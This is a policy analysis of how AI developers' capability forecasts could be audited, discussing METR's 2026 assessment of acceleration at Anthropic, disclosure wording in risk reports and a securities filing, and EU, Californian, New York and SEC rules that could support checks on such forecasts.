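Staff who fear their managers' reaction may be more candid if nobody can identify them. To measure this effect, the company can randomly divide, say, 60 researchers into two groups and ask both for the probability of a doubling within a year. One group answers under their own names and the other anonymously. If the median is 20% in the named group and 35% in the anonymous group, the 15-point gap is an estimate of how much the fear of being identified lowers the answers, though a rough one with only 30 people in each group.

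Anonymity would also have prevented the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's February survey, because the company would not have known whom to message.

Anonymous staff still own shares and work for a particular department, so their forecasts may be biased in the same way as named ones. In a small team, a manager may recognise someone from their answer or writing style. Full anonymity would also make it impossible to score individuals or to question someone whose forecast differs sharply from the rest. An outside party can solve most of these problems by giving each forecaster a code and keeping the list of names. The company sees only the codes, while the outside party can match forecasts with outcomes and pass on questions without revealing who answered them.

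## What an outside review inside Anthropic found

The closest thing so far to a process audit of capability projections took place at Anthropic in 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published two documents on 5 November. One estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. The other reviews what the company wrote about automated research in its August Risk Report.

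Anthropic published that Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. It also wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* described "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before.

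Anthropic's claim compares research done with AI to research done without it, while METR's main estimate compares the current pace of progress to the past pace. The two figures can't be compared directly because they would match only if progress without AI had continued at its old rate.

### What METR examined

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. The staff held about 15 interviews, a quarter as many as Bernanke's team held at the Bank of England, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

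Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR's assessment. It includes measurements from pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) and from reinforcement learning, scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and "forecasts of a future model's metrics". Outsiders almost never see capability projections like these forecasts.

METR accepts donations but no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Companies do give it access to models and free usage. For this project, METR used Anthropic's free usage mostly to analyse data. The arrangement removes the most obvious financial conflict, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill if it wants to return for another review.

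Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it could recalculate a trend from the scores it received but could not rerun a test to check whether a score was right.

The dates on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees were among the most useful records. Outsiders normally have only release dates, which can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose one model scored 10 points higher than another and reached employees a year later. If the company released the older model four months after employees got it and the newer one after one month, the release dates would show a gain of 10 points in nine months, or 13.3 points a year instead of 10. The internal dates also let an analyst include models that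 are never released, such as "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August and, according to The Next Web, has no plans to ship.

### The acceleration in AECI scores

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR reported several ranges around its estimates, and each allows for a different kind of error:

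| Figure | What the range allows for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval around 1.9) | Uncertainty in each model's score | The choice of models, and the assumptions used to build the index |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | The uncertainty in the scores under each of those alternatives |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence | Work that is hard to specify and grade |

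The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes the method is correct, so it does not mean that the true acceleration has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate depends on the method. According to Brinsa, it comes from changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

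A made-up benchmark shows why this assumption has such a large effect. Suppose a model solves every task below its ability level, and the best model solved 50% of the tasks two years ago, 70% a year ago and 95% today. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, each percentage point represents the same gain in ability. The best score rose 20 points in the first year and 25 in the second, so progress sped up by a factor of 1.25.

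If task difficulty instead follows a bell curve, few tasks are very hard, and a model must become much more capable to solve the last of them. Going from 50% to 70% then takes a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, and going from 70% to 95% takes 1.12. With the same scores, the acceleration is now about 2.1 times.

Uncertainty about the method adds to the uncertainty in the scores. The 95% interval runs from 21% below the estimate of 1.9 to 47% above it. If the most extreme alternatives had intervals of the same relative width, the full span would run from about 0.9 to 4.3. This rough illustration suggests that AECI scores alone cannot rule out an unchanged pace of progress under the least favourable assumptions, so METR also needed other evidence to support its case for a doubling.

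It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If a model family that normally gains 10 points a year gains 19, an unusually good model may have added 9 points once, or the yearly pace may have risen to 19. Only the next year's gain, 10 or 19 points, would distinguish the two. Mowshowitz considers it valid, from the public models alone, to read Claude Mythos as a one-time jump with no change in the underlying rate. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend. He adds that they raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

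METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and found an acceleration of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger. For example, if scores now rise by 19 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 when the earlier pace was 10 points a year, but 1.4 when it was 13.6. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the starting period and whether they had already seen the results for other periods.

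### METR's overall estimate

Based on all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program run faster. Choosing which research question to pursue next is much harder to grade, so the estimate may not hold for that kind of work.

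According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR found acceleration only because it was looking for it. It also suggests that informed outsiders had forecast too low, which they too should examine in a look-back review.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This figure was a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

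Some of the visible evidence is weak, including informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about a 12-fold speedup. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Colleagues can normally see who added a reaction on Slack, so the votes were probably neither anonymous nor independent.

Cotra points out that the answer is close to her own estimate of the labour speed-up now needed to double progress. Her simple model gives 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because researchers who work faster use up the easier discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more labour. But the two numbers may agree by coincidence, since she calls her figure very uncertain and METR's trials found that programmers could misjudge even whether AI was speeding them up.

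One interviewee said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they test far more ideas. An auditor could check this by counting the experiments in the company's computing records and finding out how many led to a lasting improvement. Both figures are needed because running ten times as many experiments will not double progress if nearly all the additional ones fail.

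### Whether the threshold was crossed

In its review of the Risk Report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI automation be a plausible cause.

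METR's headline figure uses all progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, so it does not settle the comparison with past progress. If that period included a slow stretch, Anthropic's fastest extended progress was quicker than the average, and doubling the average would not be enough to double that faster pace.

The evidence about the cause is stronger. If AI accounts for anywhere near 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it is clearly a plausible cause, although outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

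Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how fast its best earlier period was, so "plausible" seems fair. Cotra's view that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold seems more confident than the public figures alone can support.

### The public and private versions of the August claim

METR could also compare the public Risk Report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

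These statements are compatible, but readers would draw different conclusions from them. If Anthropic's belief was a bell curve centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would give a 37% chance that the factor was already above 2. If the company thought 1.9 was too high and used 1.8 instead, the chance would still be 25%. A company whose belief was centred on 1.3, with the same spread, would give a chance of only about 1% but could publish the same sentence, so readers could not tell these companies apart from the public wording.

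METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

Anthropic's wording can reasonably be defended. The company's best estimate was below 2, and it suspected the true value was lower still, so the sentence reported what it believed. The 1.97 estimate comes from a single indicator, and others may have been lower. Outsiders could notice the difference only because Anthropic gave METR the private version. After METR's publication, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

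METR's October figures also give the wording some support. With the old pace of progress set at 1 and the new pace at 2, other causes would have raised the pace to only 1.2 if AI supplied 80% of the increase. Progress would then be about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would be without AI. At the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old level before AI had doubled it. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing during the earlier period. If AI was already helping then, the pace without it would be below 1.2 and the true ratio above 1.7.

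This defence of the wording covers only the present, but the threshold also applies if Anthropic *expects* a doubling. If a company puts the current factor just below 2 and is still training better models, it would need a specific reason to expect the factor to stay there. An auditor should ask whether Anthropic forecast the factor in August, what period the forecast covered, and what the result was. If there was no forecast, Anthropic had assessed only the part of its rule that concerns the present.

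### The November filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's review. In the week METR published, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

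If Anthropic had said it *observed* a doubling, readers would have asked whether the doubling had already begun by July, as METR thought plausible. An expected doubling can be new in November even if the August report was correct. Anthropic therefore had something to gain from basing its statement on a forecast, but this doesn't mean the basis was false. Given how much METR's estimates vary with the method, Anthropic may have been more confident about its next models than about its measurements of the present ones.

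The forecasts that METR saw could help settle this. Anthropic had made them by 29 October, 12 days before the amended filing. An auditor would want to know when staff first produced them and whether they implied a doubling. If staff already had a forecast that implied a doubling in early August, the company arguably met its threshold then. If the forecasts changed sharply in early November, the auditor should look for the test result or training decision that changed them.

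The filing's explanation contains no rate, date or probability, so nobody will be able to score it. A scorable version might state a 70% chance that AECI will rise by more than a specified number of points over the next twelve months. Anthropic could give the full forecast to METR confidentially if publishing it would help competitors.

The sequence also offers a rough test for tailoring. Anthropic was below the threshold in its August safety report and above it in its November investor document, which resembles the invented example of a low safety figure and a high investor figure. But the documents are three months apart, and with a central estimate so close to 2, even slight real progress could have moved the company above the threshold. A fair comparison would need the estimates that Anthropic's safety staff and the people who wrote its investor document were using on the same day.

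### How much of a process audit it was

METR set out to measure acceleration and examined Anthropic's forecasts only as part of that work. As a process audit, the review was strongest on data. METR obtained internal scores with useful dates, made its own estimate and tested how much the answer depended on the method. Financial auditors do much the same when they make their own estimate and compare it with management's.

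Confirming that the data were complete is harder. METR had records of training compute, which an auditor could match against the list of models to find any missing ones. Anthropic could decline requests, so an auditor would also need a list of the refusals. A refusal to share one benchmark might be trivial, or it might leave out the only result that disagreed with the rest.

METR's work only partly covered overrides. By comparing the public and private reports, METR found a change in wording, a kind of override that a spreadsheet would not show. But the private report was already a finished document that executives had approved. If an analyst had first written 2.1 and someone had lowered it to just below 2, both reports would contain the lower figure. To reconstruct how the estimate developed, an auditor would need earlier drafts, a log of changes and records of approval, and METR's list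 of what it received mentions none of these.

Incentives were outside METR's main question. Its 15 or so interviews brought out disagreement about the causes of the acceleration, but finding out whether staff slant their forecasts takes a different kind of interview. An auditor would ask people separately what they expected before they knew the official figure, and whether a different figure would have harmed them in any way. Such interviews would have been especially useful in the months before a share sale, when a statement about the pace of progress could affect both the company's valuation and its safety obligations.

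METR has seen an Anthropic forecast before its outcome was known. If it kept a dated copy, it can compare the forecast with the finished model's results and report the error, even if both numbers stay confidential. It could also say whether the forecast was more accurate than simply extending the AECI trend. One comparison would reveal little about Anthropic's forecasting skill, but repeating it for each new model would start an outside record, which no AI developer has yet.

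Cotra raises a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026). She thinks outside evaluators should eventually verify companies' safety claims, but worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The August claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" supports her objection, because it came without a public definition of how to measure the factor. METR could call the wording uninformative but could hardly prove it wrong. An auditor can still check who wrote such a sentence, what they knew and what they removed, but can't judge whether it was true until the company defines the quantity.

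### Redactions and access

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

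Anthropic said it redacted confidential details to keep competitors from using them to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because if METR had explained which training methods worked best and how much each one helped, rivals could have copied them. The report would then have sped up the development it was warning about. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he also called the details commercially sensitive. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting a passage that was merely embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

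METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement was uncertain because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Another team with the same files might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5.

A second evaluator could therefore read the complete version and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion they cannot check. Anthropic could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, since a training method that gives it an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year.

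The terms were still better than in the spring. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication, whereas it could only make redactions for the November documents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and compared the team to examiners who work inside banks. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

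This access began only near the end of METR's eleven weeks, so the November assessment is not a full test of it. The next report will show whether "narrow" means that readers see more of the evidence. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Working on Anthropic's hardware and in its offices protects confidential information, but it also makes evaluators operationally dependent on the company, because Anthropic controls the systems they need.

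OpenAI made comparable agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, which it described in its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors reduces the reliance on one team's judgement only if at least two of them examine the same question.

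The agreed scope matters most for an audit of forecasts. An assessor who is allowed to examine a model's behaviour but not the company's planning documents could not compare the safety team's projection with the chip orders. Delays could also do particular harm. If an assessor finds in March that a forecast for June is far too low, but the finding isn't published until July, the public learns of the problem after the security team has run out of time.

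Because METR is present at both companies, its staff could ask both for forecasts of the same public benchmark on the same date and score them by the same rule, which would avoid having to compare two internal indexes. But confidentiality terms may prevent METR from using what it learns at one company to question the other, and if its staff tend to overlook a certain kind of problem, they will miss it in both assessments.

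## What regulators can check

METR saw Anthropic's forecasts because the company agreed to show them. Regulators can demand documents from an unwilling company, but most of the rules they enforce concern models that already exist. The European Union has gone furthest towards asking about future models. Developers can choose to follow its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

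### The EU's timeline measure

Developers who sign the code's safety chapter write a framework that divides each serious risk into levels, called *systemic risk tiers*, which they define mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and each risk needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Every signatory must cover four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

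The forecasting duty is in Measure 1.1(2)(c), which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. For each risk with tiers, signatories must include in their framework estimates of when they reasonably foresee having a model above the "highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and signatories may draw on surveys or forecasts they produce with other companies. They must also justify the estimates, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

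The measure concerns models a company will *have*, so it includes models the company never releases. The words "reasonably foresee" mean that the company is judged by what it could have known, much as accounting estimates are under ISA 540. A company can therefore get the date wrong without breaking the code. One of the chapter's recitals adds that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

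Allowing providers to give a bare range, such as "12 to 24 months", is a weakness because nobody can score the estimate properly without knowing whether the provider is 50% or 95% confident. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a better template, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date.

Suppose a provider enters 4, 12 and 30 months for cyber offence, and its engineers need 9 months to prepare the safeguards. If the probability rises evenly from 10% at 4 months to 50% at 12 months, there is about a 35% chance that a model will exceed the tier before the safeguards are ready. Someone who saw only the 12-month median would think there was enough time.

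METR's template has no space for last year's estimate, the name of anyone who changed the figure, or a rule for deciding when a model has exceeded the tier. The last omission matters less if the tier is precise. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. One test for the research tier is whether a model more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers' work, which is much harder to settle, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed.

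Other parts of the chapter affect the evidence behind the estimate. Under Measure 3.1, providers gather model-independent information about each risk. The measure lists eight example methods, including "forecasting of general trends" in areas such as algorithmic efficiency, computing, data and energy use. Because these are only examples, a provider could use literature reviews and interviews instead, though its timeline would then be harder to justify. Measure 3.5 requires providers to make "best efforts" to collect information for the timelines by monitoring models after release.

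Providers must also report how they plan to develop a model further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capability. An auditor could compare that description with the timeline. A provider that expects a large jump in hacking ability by spring should not also estimate that the next cyber tier is two years away.

The record-keeping rules cover approved estimates better than the steps that led to them. A provider must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, keep the timelines up to date, and attach a dated changelog to every new version. Successive versions will therefore preserve the approved estimates. For the steps before approval, Measure 10.1 requires providers only to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment, and they may wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. An account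 that staff write a year later is a poor substitute for a log they kept at the time, because by then they will know how the forecast turned out.

### OpenAI's framework as a test case

OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework gives no timeline for reaching the next tier. OpenAI may still have met its commitment, because signatories are allowed to publish a summary and remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may hold an estimate that the public cannot see.

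OpenAI's tiers are public, and they would make a timeline difficult to write. The highest cyber tier that OpenAI defined in May covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This closely resembles the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. If Astra also reached the top cyber tier, OpenAI has no higher tier left to forecast and would have to define one to satisfy the code.

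OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and gives no tiers for it. The timeline measure applies only to risks that have tiers, so a provider that sets none has no dates to estimate. The code closes this loophole by separately requiring tiers for all four compulsory risks, but an official who looked only for missing timelines could overlook the missing tiers.

A timeline would also need to specify what counts as reaching a tier. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. This is a sensible precaution, but it can make the recorded date months earlier than it would be if the company waited for proof. A forecaster who predicted when there would be proof could be right about the model and still appear to have predicted too late a date.

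### Pooling the industry's forecasts

The AI Office's taskforce with the code's signatories discussed forecasting at its third meeting, in March 2026. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the timeline estimates as a central proposal, although the code had contained them since July 2025. The newer idea was to combine forecasts from across the industry on trends such as computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data supply. The Commission wanted a view of the sector that no single provider could give.

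CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the next meeting, on 17 July, without mentioning pooled forecasts, so the idea may not have got beyond discussion. At that meeting the AI Office said that companies should use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. These clauses let a provider go ahead with a more capable model because competitors may be deploying unsafe ones. To use one, a provider has to judge what competitors have or will soon have, so an auditor should ask for that forecast too.

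Pooling forecasts could hide the most important one. If five providers expect to exceed a tier in 4, 14, 15, 16 and 18 months, the median is 15 months, even though one company expects to do so in 4. The AI Office would still have to read the individual estimates. It should also collect them before anyone sees the pooled result. Otherwise companies may copy the median, and the pool would then contain less information than the number of forecasts suggests.

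Pooled forecasts can still reveal what one company predicted, even with names removed. Suppose five companies' forecasts average 14 months, for a total of 70. One company then leaves, the other four keep their forecasts, and the new average is 13 months, for a total of 52. Anyone can subtract 52 from 70 to find that the departing company forecast 18 months. Publishing rounded medians, and only when enough companies contribute, would make such calculations much harder.

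### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may request the documents that providers must keep by law and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Each request has to state its purpose, legal basis and deadline. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

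It is debatable whether this power covers the working papers behind a forecast. The AI Office could reasonably argue that it needs to see the data and assumptions to judge a provider's justification. A company could reply that the AI Act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not mention timelines, which appear only in a voluntary code. The AI Office's argument looks stronger for companies that rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* permits. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, can demonstrate compliance in another way, but Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information.

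The AI Office began using the power quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk, the duty that the timelines serve.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The office could use these powers to determine whether an earlier forecast came true, though they would not directly show how staff forecast the next model. The developer would no longer be the only judge of both its forecast and the outcome, as OpenAI was with Astra.

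Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request corrective measures. Christoph notes that during this procedure a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and that the Commission can make them binding. A provider whose forecasts had repeatedly been too late could offer to keep a forecast register, which the Commission could then make a legal duty for that company.

Regulators can also get information from employees. The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An analyst could use it to report that a manager lowered a forecast without recording the change, which an official would not find by reading the approved framework.

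### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it redefines a threshold. A report on each new model must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The company also regularly sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments for models it uses internally. None of these documents has to contain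 a dated estimate of future capabilities.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still cover some forecasts. A company that publicly called a dangerous capability distant while its own staff expected it within months would have trouble relying on the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and investigators could compare these with the public versions.

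New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and they amended it in early 2026. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. The amended Act does not require capability projections either, but the office can make rules, so it might be able to ask for more information without a new law.

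Officials in both states will therefore learn how a company recognises a dangerous model, but not when it expects to have one. They would need a provision like the EU's to find that out.

### Projections for investors

Securities law matters because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and has made a claim about future models in its filing. US companies do not have to publish projections, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets limits for those that do. Under Item 10(b) of its Regulation S-K, managers who include a projection in a filing must have a reasonable basis for it and present it in good faith. The SEC encourages them to disclose their most important assumptions and warns against projecting only favourable items. It also suggests that they consider telling investors how accurate their earlier projections were, a modest form of look-back review.

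Item 10(b) deals mainly with financial figures such as revenue and earnings. It applies less clearly to a statement that future models will double the pace of AI progress, unless the company uses that statement to support a financial projection. The general rules against misleading investors apply in either case. Companies must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results materially, which could include a threshold that would delay an important product.

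The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives established public companies strong protection, called a *safe harbour*, against private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. The safe harbour applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, although the SEC can grant further exemptions.

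A company selling shares for the first time must rely on older defences. Under the SEC's Rule 175, a projection the rule covers is not fraudulent unless the company made it without a reasonable basis or without good faith. Courts may also dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the projection. Investors who sue the company over its registration statement need not prove that it intended to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a document can mislead if the document omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion.

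Anthropic's November statement about its threshold seems to be this kind of opinion. A forecast dated before the filing, kept with its data and reasoning, would be good evidence that the company had a reasonable basis for the opinion. But the same record could help an investor who sued if it shows that staff were deeply divided or that someone changed the forecast just before the filing.

While reviewing an offering, SEC staff can use Rule 418 to request recent internal reports about broad aspects of a company's business, operations or products, which could plausibly include a capability forecast. But their task is to protect investors from misleading disclosure, so they have little reason to pursue a low forecast that worries a safety engineer if it would not affect an investor's decision.

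### Six checks, from light to intrusive

The following table combines the audit methods and legal powers described so far. No regulator has adopted it. Each check requires more access than the one before.

| Check | Evidence needed | Failure it catches | Does a present power support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast exists | A timeline for each risk | The company has not planned for the next tier | Yes for EU signatories; SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require one |
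| It is dated and specific | Percentile dates, and a rule for deciding when a model has exceeded the tier | The wording fits almost any outcome | Partly: the code requires a timeline and reasons but accepts a range without a probability |
| It matches other statements | Projections for regulators, investors and planners on the same date | The company tailors its forecast to the audience | Partly: the AI Office and SEC staff can each request documents, for different purposes |
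| Staff log overrides | A forecast register with every earlier figure | Someone moves a forecast below a threshold without a good reason | Weakly: providers track "key decisions" but may compile them later |
| An auditor can reproduce a sample | The original data, code and assumptions | The forecast omits a model or contains an error | Arguably, under Article 91, if the AI Office can show that it needs the files |
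| Staff have reviewed past errors | Old forecasts, outcomes and explanations | The same bias recurs | Partly: providers allow for uncertainty in their safety margins, but need not publish a review |

Officials in Brussels could start on the first two checks now, using the frameworks they already hold. They could also try the third on Anthropic, which has signed the code. Its unredacted framework should contain a timeline for loss of control, a risk that includes self-improvement. If, after 10 November, that timeline still put the next tier years away, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why investors had heard something different. The explanation might simply be that the EU tier and Anthropic's own threshold measure different things.

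The code gives regulators a basis for the last check. It requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the limits of their assessments, and the code gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. Suppose a provider's last three forecasts of when it would reach a tier were each six months too late. An official could ask why its current safety margin does not allow for another six-month error.

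Logging overrides has the weakest support, and the AI Office could strengthen it without new legislation by publishing guidance on what a properly justified timeline contains, such as percentile dates, the previous estimate, the reason for any change and the names of those who approved it. The code's chairs, the independent experts who led its drafting, expected the AI Office to add such guidance as circumstances changed, and wanted the code reviewed about every two years. If developers' staff had to record changes when they made them, the AI Office could use an Article 91 request to obtain records from the time rather than an account reconstructed later.

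### Would companies stop writing forecasts down?

The most serious objection to these checks is that they could discourage companies from keeping the records the checks depend on. A manager who knows that a regulator or an investor's lawyer may read a forecast can discuss it aloud and write down only the conclusion. The company would forecast as much as before, but outsiders, and perhaps its own board, would know less about how it made its forecasts.

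EU signatories must write a timeline, but they can make it less informative by giving a wide range, such as 6 to 60 months, that will almost certainly contain the answer. The AI Office can discourage this by asking for percentiles and comparing them with the company's plans. For example, if engineers are working to a deadline next March, someone at the company must expect a narrower range.

If officials penalise companies for wrong forecasts, they will encourage vague forecasts and fewer records. They would do better to accept honest errors, in line with the recital on future developments, and penalise only missing or misleading records. They should also scrutinise early and late forecast dates equally. If every early date brought an investigation and every late one was accepted without question, forecasters would have a reason to choose late dates, and forecasting too late is the more dangerous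 mistake.

European officials cannot promise how an American court will treat the same documents, so part of the objection still holds. A company preparing to sell shares has more reason to fear a private lawsuit than a patient regulator. But it also needs to prove that it had a reasonable basis for what it told investors, which it can hardly do without written forecasts. An auditor can also report any major decision, such as a chip order, made without a recorded forecast.

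### Secrets and competition

A capability forecast can reveal when a company plans to launch a model, how much computing power it expects to have and which training methods seem to be working. The AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, but that duty would do little to repair the harm from a leak or hack. An office holding the unredacted plans of every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies.

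Regulators can reduce the danger by collecting less information. To reproduce a trend line, an auditor needs the models' dates and scores and the forecasting code, but not details of how the models were trained. For most forecasts, a regulator could keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, then inspect a few complete files at the company's offices. METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems suggests that such inspections are practical. Regulators who keep no copies would depend on the company to preserve the originals, although the fingerprints would reveal any later changes.

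Pooling forecasts could break EU competition law, which restricts exchanges of commercially sensitive information between rivals, especially about what they intend to do next. If every developer learned that its competitors expected no major advance for a year, each might feel less pressure to improve its products or cut its prices. Companies that slow down together may break the law even if some people worried about AI risk would welcome the slowdown. The code allows providers to share information for risk assessment only in compliance with EU law, so it does not exempt them from competition rules.

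The danger is much smaller if companies send their forecasts separately to the AI Office or an independent body and receive only broad results. The organiser should leave out launch dates and prices, and could delay publication until the figures are less useful for commercial planning. Sharing only general trends, such as the growth of computing across the industry, would raise fewer problems than revealing when rivals expect to reach a particular tier.

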